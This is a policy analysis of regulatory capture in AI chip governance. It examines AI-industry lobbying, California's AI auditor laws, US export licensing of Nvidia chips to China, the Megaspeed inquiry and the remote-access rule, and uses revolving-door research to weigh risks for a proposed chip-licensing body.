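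OpenAI and Anthropic spent millions on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, a record for each, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Companies together spent a record $130 million on AI lobbying in 2025.

Lobbying totals leave out other spending. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had given $1 million to President Trump's inauguration and another $1 million to dine with him, and that the company had pledged $25 million towards a White House ballroom. She also accused Huang of lobbying chip restrictions out of the previous year's defence bill, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). The sums she listed come to $27 million, almost eight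 times Legis1's lobbying figure for 2025. Warren is one of Nvidia's harshest critics, and her list does not show what the money achieved.

### Helping to design their own overseers

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state designate private "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register. OpenAI, whose systems these organizations may assess, announced its support for both bills that day and called for mandatory national safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, had opposed the bills.

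SB 813 became less generous to developers as it moved through the legislature. The summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early version would have let the state's attorney general appoint private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. A later draft would have let a new state commission appoint these bodies and charge them fees. In the final version, an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, appoints them, and the summary no longer mentions the fees or the presumption. A court may still treat an audit as relevant evidence.

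A change in what audits cover may also have helped developers. An analysis for the California Assembly described a draft in which an audit could test whether a model complied with state law or met an advanced safety standard. The enacted definition covers the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A company could have good internal controls and still release an unsafe model.

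The state chooses who may act as a verifier, but audits are voluntary and the final summary lists no public funding for them. A developer would therefore presumably choose and pay a verifier from the approved list. AB 1405 bars auditors with financial interests likely to impair their objectivity. It also bars auditors from assigning anyone who was responsible for the audited work at the client within the past 12 months. Verifiers must also report funding that bears on their independence. These rules could catch an auditor who owned shares in a client, but every auditor would still have a reason to please their clients.

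None of this proves that OpenAI shaped the laws. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* names the non-profit Fathom as the bill's source, meaning the organisation that proposed it. A company can also endorse a finished law without having influenced it.

Developers also care about how long a review can take. A draft federal order in May 2026 would have given the government 90 days to examine powerful new models. President Trump put off signing it after the industry objected, according to PPC Land, and the version he signed allowed 30 days. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the result. A key-holding body would face the same pressure to limit the time it spends on an application.

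Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It gives companies more freedom than California does. Each company promised to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the controls, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and have a board committee oversee the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length. The signatories also agreed to meet to set standards, and conceded that it might make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology evolved.

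The accord is voluntary and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor prescribes a testing method. In practice, each company can choose its own auditor and help write the standard that the auditor applies. If a government later modeled chip licensing on the accord, the companies would initially control the audit stage.

### Do rival interests cancel out?

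If Nvidia and the developers want different things, their lobbying might balance out and leave the key-holding body free to serve the public. The economist Gary Becker published the best-known version of this argument in 1983. In his model, groups spend money to win political influence, and when one group gains influence, another loses it. A wasteful rule costs the losers more than it gives the winners, so the losers have more reason to fight it. Becker also recognised that some groups apply pressure better than others, partly because fewer of their members leave the work to the rest.

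The argument works best against exclusionary capture by a chipmaker. Suppose a security standard that only Nvidia's chips could meet would earn Nvidia $300 million and cost AMD and its customers $400 million. AMD and its customers are few, rich and well informed, and they could afford to outspend Nvidia. Chipmakers and frontier developers are also divided over exports to China, since Nvidia wants the sales while Anthropic has argued for tighter limits.

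Relying on chipmakers and frontier developers to check each other works badly against corrosive capture, because both groups may want the same thing. Suppose yearly licences would earn Nvidia $50 million more than weekly ones and save developers $40 million in paperwork, but would cause $150 million of expected harm to the public through smuggling. The public would lose more than the companies gained, but no company would have a reason to spend money on preventing it. Start-ups shut out by costly paperwork would have almost as little power to object, especially those not yet founded.

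Nvidia might defend the start-ups, since they are also its customers. Whether it did would depend partly on its investments. If a rule raised a large developer's value by G and cost Nvidia L in profits on sales to smaller labs, a chipmaker that owned a share s of the developer would gain from the rule whenever

sG > L.

With G at $2 billion and L at $100 million, a stake of more than 5 per cent would turn Nvidia from an opponent into a supporter. A chip shortage would have a similar effect without any investment, because L would be close to zero if Nvidia could sell every chip it made to the large developers.

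Such ties are common. Kirkwood (2025) reports in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* that Britain's competition authority found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Nvidia, Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. French officials raised concerns about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. In 2025 Nvidia also announced a partnership worth up to $100 billion with OpenAI and agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

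Chip supply can also give developers a reason to side with chipmakers. Nvidia has acknowledged that it allocates chips to the customers it thinks will use them soonest, and American antitrust officials have looked into whether it penalises buyers who also use other suppliers. Even if it doesn't, a developer waiting for its next delivery might hesitate to oppose Nvidia over a licensing rule.

A chipmaker's investment does not always stop a developer from speaking against its interests. In January 2026, two months after Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. But he was defending a policy that also held back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Opposing Nvidia over longer licences would be a harder test of his independence, because Anthropic would benefit from them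 too.

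## What does US chip export licensing show about Nvidia's influence?

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can already stop Nvidia from selling a chip abroad. It decides case by case who may receive the most advanced chips, which makes it the closest existing equivalent to a key-holding body. Its decisions in 2025 and 2026 show what Nvidia has won and lost, although most have more than one plausible explanation.

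### How BIS decides, and with how many people

An exporter that needs a licence applies to BIS, and officials from the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments decide the case. The Straits Times' *US approved 192 licences for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2023) gives a rare sample of their work. In the first three months of 2022, under President Biden, they handled 242 applications to supply Chinese companies on the Entity List, Commerce's trade blacklist, approving 192, denying 19 and returning 31 without action. BIS replied to critics that most of the goods were low-technology and that exporters tend to apply when they expect to succeed. Because 79 per cent of these applications were approved under Biden, a high approval rate under President Trump would not by itself show that Nvidia had influenced anyone.

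BIS licences generally last four years and govern shipments. Once a chip has arrived, BIS can send inspectors or block the customer's next purchase, but it cannot stop the chip from working. An offline licence would give the issuer that power, and the issuer would have to reassess the customer at every renewal.

BIS would struggle to do that with its present staff. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that the bureau had grown from 403 to 585 funded positions over 12 years without a long-term workforce plan. Congress gave BIS $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, and the administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027. In July 2026 Kessler (2026), the under secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the enforcement unit had 299 positions and 25 officials stationed overseas. He wanted to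 raise those numbers to 669 and 65. He also asked for 38 more positions in the licensing unit, to hire engineers and other technical experts.

Ordinary exporters have found BIS hard to reach. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* notes that the budget request does nothing about the backlog of licence applications, and cites reports that BIS told its licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants.

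### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to fall within earlier American limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for it, which in practice barred it from the Chinese market. The administration changed its mind in July, and in August BIS started granting licences after Nvidia agreed to give the government a share of the revenue.

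The reversal helped Nvidia, but the same administration had imposed the restriction only three months earlier, so either Nvidia's influence grew very quickly or something else had changed. President Trump was negotiating with China over trade and export controls at the time and could offer a concession on chips. Nvidia wanted the change, which meets one part of Carpenter and Moss's test, but the negotiations make it hard to tell how much of the change Nvidia caused.

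The second decision was larger. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In January, BIS wrote the decision into a rule that replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of applications for these licences.

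The rule, as quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), also requires an applicant to show that the sale will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers. The applicant must also show that the Chinese buyer has compliance procedures, including screening its own customers, and that an independent US laboratory has tested the product.

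The public learned the results only because Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish confidential licensing records. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* puts the approvals at 879,868, for applications between December 2025 and May 2026.

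BIS approved about 26 per cent of the chips requested. An outsider cannot judge from this how strict BIS was, because unapproved applications may be pending rather than refused, and companies may have asked for more than they expected to get. The approved quantities are oddly similar. Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba and Tencent and a similar number to ByteDance, while AMD received approvals of about the same size for ByteDance and Tencent subsidiaries. Officials may have capped sales for each pairing of buyer and seller, but such a cap would show little about how closely they examined each buyer.

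Four of the buyers, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, are on the Pentagon's list of companies that it says have ties to China's military. Together they account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 per cent. In Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had seriously reviewed the security risks. The committee also alleged that Nvidia had proposed to rely on possible smuggling fronts for some sales. Nvidia replied that the approvals carried strict conditions and limited volumes. Commerce said that the January rule had added significant security requirements.

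Few of these chips have reached China. None had shipped by 11 May, and in July Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very small. Nvidia says it has since stopped them. The harm so far is therefore much smaller than the number of approvals suggests. But the approvals matter more for judging BIS, which could not have known that so few chips would ship.

Policy clearly moved towards what Nvidia wanted, but it is harder to establish whether it moved away from the public interest. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House hearing in January that selling H200 chips to China would "supercharge" its military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The White House's top technology adviser defended the decision in the administration's first public testimony on the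 new policy. Nvidia argued that American chipmakers should be able to compete and that the sales would support well-paid jobs, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

An auditor could check BIS's approvals against its own conditions without settling that argument. The conditions are specific enough for a critic to prove that an approval broke them. Any analysis the administration did of the H200 decision would also be useful. In December 2025, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China asked Commerce for a briefing on the "evidence and analysis" behind the decision (Moolenaar, 2025). If the analysis came before the decision and supported it, the case for capture would weaken considerably.

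It is also unclear whether Huang's lobbying caused the change. An elected president made the decision, and Carpenter and Moss are slower to suspect capture when deregulation comes through elected channels. Trump also had a diplomatic reason for it. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip". Meeks complained in July that Commerce had added no Chinese company to an export control list since October, the longest such gap in more than a decade, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*.

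Meeks meant this as criticism, but it is some of the better evidence that Nvidia was not the main cause. Export controls cover far more than AI chips, and Nvidia had no obvious reason to lobby for a pause that helped Chinese companies in every other industry. Trade diplomacy explains both the pause and the H200 decision, but not why the president chose the H200 as a concession. Huang's lobbying might explain that choice.

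### Two bills in Congress

Nvidia's role is clearest in the case of the GAIN AI Act, proposed by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. It would have given American companies first claim on AI chips before Nvidia or its rivals could sell them to China. Senators attached it to the annual defence bill in 2025. Eastland reported that Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it, with the White House's support, and that the provision was left out of the final package. *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House*, a Bloomberg opinion column in BusinessWorld, noted that the administration cleared the H200 for export in the same week.

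At the Senate hearing in December 2026, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the bill. His figure is higher than Legis1's incomplete count for 2025, and he may have included money that Nvidia spent on other bills. Banks also quoted Huang as calling the proposal "detrimental" to the country. Huang had made the remark to reporters but said he did not recall it.

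This episode meets the third part of the test better than the H200 decision does, because Nvidia openly opposed the provision, paid people to get it removed and got the result it wanted. However, the White House's opposition might have been enough without Nvidia. It is also debatable whether the provision served the public interest. Giving American buyers priority would help the country if chips were scarce, but it would most directly benefit large American cloud companies and AI developers, which are also an industry interest. Congress removed the provision, so BIS was not the body under pressure.

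BIS's January rule later included a weaker version of the same idea, requiring that a sale not reduce the capacity available to American customers. BIS can change that condition on its own, while changing Banks's version would have taken another act of Congress, so Nvidia was better off with the rule.

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, days after Trump cleared the H200. His draft covered any processor at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Commerce would have to notify Congress of a proposed sale to an adversary country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee would then have 30 days to review the licence and could block it, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). Bloomberg Government compared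 the arrangement to congressional oversight of arms sales. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, opposed the bill. Mast's House committee approved it 42 to 2 on 21 January, with one member voting present, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

A review like this would make capture harder, since a company that had won over BIS would also have to win over two congressional committees. But it would give the committees' members a new favour to grant. With offline licences, Congress could not take 30 days to review each weekly renewal, so it would have to review customers when they first applied and leave renewals to the issuer. A large customer under investigation would most want leniency at the renewal stage.

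By early December 2026 House and Senate leaders had agreed to put the AI OVERWATCH Act into the next defence bill. The committee's version would have banned sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least two years. On 1 December Lau and colleagues described an updated version as a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. Three days later Eastland wrote that the ban would last at least 18 months. Congress had not yet published the text, so it was unclear which account was right or whether the 30-day review survived.

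### The Megaspeed inquiry

The most serious accusation about Nvidia's access to BIS concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment for data centres in Southeast Asia. Renting computing power to its Chinese customers, who included Alibaba, was not in itself illegal, but American authorities suspected that some restricted chips were being sent on to China. Megaspeed denies it, and no court or agency has announced a finding that it broke the law.

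The public record comes mainly from a New York Times investigation published on 9 November 2026 and a joint statement from the Commerce and Justice departments, which MeriTalk dates to 17 November. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the investigation for The Next Web without independently verifying it. The investigation and the joint statement overlap only in part.

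| Date | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity | Joint statement |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS agents and Singaporean police inspect the company and interview its chief executive | Joint statement |
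| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emails the agents; they decline to meet him | New York Times |
| Late 2025 | The Justice Department takes over, with a criminal investigation | Both, but only the New York Times gives a date |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce puts Megaspeed on the Entity List | Lau and colleagues |

The dispute centres on an email in which, according to the Times, Teter wrote that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact the agents about the case. The agents refused the meeting and forwarded the correspondence to Kessler, who told them to handle the case strictly by the book, a Commerce official told the newspaper. Some officials nevertheless thought the contact had breached procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work.

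NDTV Profit notes that there is no evidence that Kessler ordered the investigators to share information or change their findings, and the sequence of events does not establish that Nvidia's email caused the transfer. Commerce says that it followed proper procedure. Nvidia says that it regularly passes information to the authorities and works with them to prevent smuggling. A supplier also has an ordinary reason to talk to investigators when the government has requested its sales records. Senator Maria Cantwell goes further in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), claiming that Commerce suspended the investigation after the email and so let Megaspeed keep acquiring chips. Her letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cites press reports for this claim, but those reports do not settle whether it is true.

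The joint statement did not mention the email or explain why Commerce had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Days earlier, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that four agencies had wanted the company on the list for months, but that "Commerce BIS has the pen". RedState is a conservative outlet that has been highly critical of the Commerce Department.

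In Carpenter and Moss's terms, the public interest is clearer here than in the H200 decision, because nobody argues that smuggling serves it. The transfer to Justice is weak evidence that policy moved away from that interest, because criminal prosecutors requested the pause and can seek heavier penalties than BIS can impose. If officials feared that Nvidia's contact had compromised the case, moving it to another department might have protected it.

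The delay over the Entity List is stronger evidence. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and Commerce listed the company 17 months later. Nvidia's ban covered only its own sales, while an earlier listing would have restricted sales by other suppliers of American technology. McGuire said that Megaspeed kept buying chips after the ban, and asked whether Nvidia had applied it to two Megaspeed subsidiaries. RedState noted that the joint statement addressed neither point.

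But June may be too early a date to count from. The departments have not explained why Nvidia acted, and Huang (2026) said in his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's decision to put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, unless Nvidia had some other reason or was being cautious. Megaspeed says that inspections by American and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no violations. Singapore is still investigating the company, according to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*.

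Some possible explanations for the delay do not involve Nvidia. Prosecutors may have wanted Commerce to wait while they built a criminal case, or the administration may have avoided a listing that would annoy Beijing during trade talks. Kessler has said that investigators have more cases and leads than they can handle, but that can hardly explain the delay when four other agencies were urging Commerce to act. Minutes of the meetings where those agencies asked for the listing could help distinguish between these explanations.

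Even on the most innocent reading, Nvidia appears to have had better access than other firms. BIS had reportedly told its licensing staff not to talk informally to applicants, while Nvidia's lawyer could tell investigators that their own superior had approved his approach. The approach went no further because the investigators refused. By the official's account, their superior backed them once they asked him, which made it easier to refuse. A captured superior could have told them not to.

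### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could often rent one in a data centre in another country, so that only the results crossed a border. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

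On 16 November, BIS filed a rule to narrow this gap, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. An H200 scores roughly 15,800, so about 760 would reach it. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

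BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Agencies do not usually announce their own rules this way. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interpreted the phrase as a sign that the departments had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

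Cantwell accuses Commerce of refusing to close a well-known loophole. The New York Times has also reported an allegation that Lutnick tried to weaken restrictions on Chinese access to chips while Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm he used to lead and his sons now run, had a client that was planning a data centre in Malaysia for a Chinese technology firm. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* describes the New York Times report. No inquiry has made a finding about the allegation.

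BIS has a partial defence. Its 2009 opinion came long before Nvidia had an AI business worth protecting, so the company did not create the loophole. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new legal authority, according to WilmerHale. If its lawyers doubted their authority, they would have hesitated whatever Nvidia wanted. But the government issued the rule before Congress had passed the bill, which suggests that legal doubt was not the only obstacle.

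The baseline therefore counts against the claim that Commerce was captured. Any case for capture would have to rest on the years when officials knew about the gap and left it open. To judge that case, outsiders would need to know whether Nvidia or its cloud customers lobbied against closing the gap, and what Commerce officials wrote in their argument with the Treasury.

The rule hurts Nvidia because its cloud customers in Southeast Asia now face more paperwork and may lose Chinese business. It hurts American customers less. According to MeriTalk, chips destined for companies headquartered in the US can go to the five named countries without the new licences if reporting requirements are met. This exemption has a security rationale, since American courts can reach those companies more easily. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in those countries, as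 exclusionary capture would.

The Treasury and the National Security Council were able to overrule a reluctant department because they had the president's authority. An independent key-holding body would have no such superior, which would protect it from political pressure but also remove the check that closed this gap.

### What the December hearing added

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after disclosures about his personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia's board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back. It had reinstated him by 23 November, after President Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed its directors, according to Lau and colleagues. Ten days later he testified before the Senate Banking Committee.

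In her opening statement, Senator Elizabeth Warren linked Nvidia's policy victories to officials' finances. She said Trump "apparently" still owned tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock and Lutnick's family "evidently" held some too, according to Hendrix. House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. These are claims by political opponents, and neither the hearing nor the inquiry has produced a finding. Huang said he was not aware that Trump had a stake in the company.

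As an example with invented figures, an official's family might own $40 million of shares in a company worth $4 trillion, or one part in 100,000. A favourable licensing decision that added $50 billion to the company's value would make the family $500,000 richer, even if nobody at the company had offered a bribe or a job, or knew about the shares.

Even if Warren is right about the shareholdings, they alone would not be capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires the industry to act with intent. An official can own a company's shares without the company doing anything. The holdings would be a conflict of interest, which can also bias decisions in the industry's favor. A key-holding body would therefore need a rule about officials' shareholdings as well as any rules about lobbying.

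The reinstatement is harder to classify because the president did the chief executive a favour, rather than the reverse. Huang testified that after his resignation Trump had called him twice to ask about his family, and that he did not believe Trump expected anything in return, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. Five Democratic senators asked why the president had intervened in such an extraordinary way. Trump may have thought Huang was good for American industry. Or he may have thought that a chief executive who owed him his job would be easier to influence, in which case the government would be gaining power over Nvidia.

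Either way, any BIS official handling an Nvidia case would know which side the president had taken, and this could affect the official's decision without an instruction from anyone. However, Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on the day of the reinstatement, so the president's support for Huang did not prevent every unwelcome decision.

Huang's one substantive concession was that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, although Nvidia had previously dismissed such accounts. In his written statement, he described a new chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on export controls, and accepted that no company could stop smuggling alone. These changes may improve Nvidia's checks on its customers, but Nvidia will appoint and pay everyone involved.

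### The decisions Nvidia lost

Nvidia's setbacks in November indicate that it does not control its regulator. By early December, Nvidia was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, Eastland reported, even though it had earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. The administration still did not allow it to sell Blackwell chips to China. Two of the measures due to be added to the defence bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, would further restrict or track its exports.

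BIS has also become tougher on exporters in general. Its penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. That increase is difficult to reconcile with corrosive capture of the whole bureau, but a few large cases can dominate such totals. One settlement, with the equipment maker Applied Materials, was worth $252 million, and the other large cases Mondaq lists involved the design-software company Cadence and the German manufacturer Bosch. Strict treatment of those companies does not show how BIS treats Nvidia. Nvidia's penalty record does not show this either, since nobody has established that it broke the rules.

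Some officials may also have agreed with Nvidia for their own reasons. Huang told the Senate that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. A trade official could believe that without having met him, reasoning that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei and strengthen it. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, the belief would count as capture only if it harmed the public and Nvidia had deliberately spread it. Nvidia promotes this argument, but officials have heard versions of it from many exporters over the years.

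The pattern of gains and losses looks most like Peltzman's model, in which a regulator gives an industry part of what it wants and retreats as public anger grows. Commerce left Megaspeed off the Entity List for 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it, despite private warnings from other agencies. The New York Times published its first story about the company and Huang on 29 October 2026. The remote-access rule followed 18 days later and the listing a week after that. Officials may already have been preparing both, but the dates suggest that publicity prompted them to act within a month, after more than a year of private warnings had not.

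## Does staff movement between firms and regulators bend decisions?

A key-holding body would need engineers who understand chip security, and many of them work for the companies it would regulate. Some of those it hired would expect to return to those companies. Economists disagree about how this revolving door affects officials' decisions.

The quid pro quo, or rent-seeking, hypothesis predicts that officials go easy on the companies they hope to join, with a future job as their reward. The rival human capital, or schooling, hypothesis predicts that officials who want a good offer will be thorough and demanding, because companies hire them for their skill and knowledge of the rules. Some theorists go further and argue that the revolving door can help the public. *Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant 1995) uses a game-theoretic model to show that it can improve the performance of regulated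 industries, partly by giving firms more reason to invest.

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi point out that officials who expect to sell their expertise may favour complicated rules, because complexity makes them more valuable when they leave. An official who designed a complicated licence application could later charge companies for help completing it. OpenAI could afford the advice and a start-up might not, so the result would resemble exclusionary capture even if the official had never favoured any company.

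### Patent examiners and their future employers

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them. They used public lists of registered patent practitioners to find out which examiners had left and who had hired them. Nearly all the employers were law firms that file applications for inventors.

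Examiners who left for these firms had an approval rate 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for applications from their future employer than for those from other firms, an increase of 12.6 to 17.6 per cent. Picking easy cases could not explain the difference, because the office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist unit.

A gap like this could still have an innocent cause. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe an examiner's decision as

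y = θx + η + ε,

where y is the protection he grants a firm, x is how much he wants to work there, and η and ε together are the protection he thinks the firm deserves. Capture means that θ is above zero. The trouble is that η may rise with x. An examiner who admired a firm's careful applications might approve more of them and, for the same reason, want to work there. He would look captured even if θ were zero.

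Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for things that would change patent examiners' job hopes without changing their opinion of the applications. Departing examiners also approved 4.2 to 7.5 percentage points more applications from firms that had not hired them but had offices in the same postal district as the firm that did. They favoured firms near their old universities, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. Admiration for good work would not explain why the approval gap for future employers averaged 16 points in years of strong private hiring but 7.4 points in weak years.

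The extra patents were also worse. Later patents cited those that examiners granted to their future employers 21 to 27 per cent less often. This could happen without a corrupt bargain, and Tabakovic and Wollmann think tacit understandings are more likely. An examiner may avoid annoying someone he is about to ask for a job.

But the departing examiners were not bad at their work. Other inventors cited the patents they granted to the remaining firms 6 to 9 per cent more often than patents their colleagues granted. A rule that kept such people out of the patent office might lower the overall quality of its decisions.

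### Lawyers, bank supervisors and executives

Studies of financial regulators mostly support the schooling hypothesis. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Of these lawyers, 31 per cent later joined private law firms. deHaan and colleagues measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether they charged the chief executive personally.

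SEC lawyers who left for private firms won larger damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, but otherwise did not differ from them. Those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC were tougher on all three measures. Compared with lawyers whose future employer was in the middle of the range for how often it handled such cases, those whose employer was at the 75th percentile won 28 per cent higher damages. Their cases were also 6.8 per cent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 per cent more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. Some results were weaker for lawyers based in Washington and for those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

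deHaan and colleagues could study only cases that the SEC had filed. A lawyer who quietly dropped an investigation would not appear in their data, and that is where a favour would be hardest to see. An official at a key-holding body could do the same by never asking why a data centre's chips had gone missing.

The patent and SEC results may both be right, since an official could be strict in general but lenient towards one company. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms, while deHaan and colleagues mainly compared lawyers who left with lawyers who stayed. The employers' interests also differed. A patent law firm benefits directly from a generous examiner because it wants approvals. A firm that defends companies against the SEC loses little when the SEC is aggressive, because its clients pay the damages and need more legal help.

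Both kinds of job would exist in a key-holding body. Officials who approve licences would resemble patent examiners, because every refusal could cost a chipmaker or cloud company money. Investigators who trace smuggled chips would be more like the SEC's lawyers, and could build a reputation by catching smugglers. The BIS agents who refused to meet Nvidia's lawyer about Megaspeed may have improved their job prospects, at least at law firms that defend exporters.

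Lucca and colleagues collected the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for the Federal Reserve or other American banking agencies. If supervisors were trading leniency for jobs, fewer of them should have left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. Instead, more left, which fits the schooling hypothesis better. Lucca and colleagues concede that the test is crude. It compares total departures with total enforcement by state and year, so it could miss an examiner who spared one bank.

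Their figures on retention matter more for a new body. About 88 per cent of those who became regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, against 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. The most educated left soonest, and more people left during booms. A key-holding body that opened during an AI boom would probably lose its best engineers first.

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied financial firms that appointed former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. A firm's share price rose by an average of 0.6 per cent on the day of the appointment, after adjusting for the industry, which could mean investors expected favours. But in the next quarter the part of the share price's movement specific to the firm was about 7.5 per cent smaller than usual, and the firm's debts fell relative to its size. Firms seem to have hired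 former regulators to manage their risks better, perhaps because the regulator had asked them to. Shive and Forster found little sign of lower fines in the two years before or after the appointment, though they could see only published enforcement, and they concluded that any quid pro quo was "not flagrant".

An official who goes to Nvidia could therefore help the public by improving the company's checks on customers, but he could also take secrets with him. George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?* (2024) describes research that found potential benefits for accounting firms that hired former regulators. It also describes a scandal at KPMG, where former staff of the US audit regulator tipped off the firm about planned inspections. For a key-holding body, a leaked inspection timetable could be worse than a lenient decision, because a smuggler who knew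 the date could borrow enough chips to fill the racks for that day.

### How closely a chip licence resembles a patent

Of the settings in these studies, patent examination is the closest match to chip licensing. Examiners make many small decisions that require technical judgement. They know which firm is filing, since its name appears at the top of each letter. Their supervisors are supposed to check their work but, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann, mostly approve it without much scrutiny. The job market is also specialised. In 2024 an examiner with two years' experience typically earned $75,000 to $104,000, while one with a law degree could start at a private firm on as much as $160,000.

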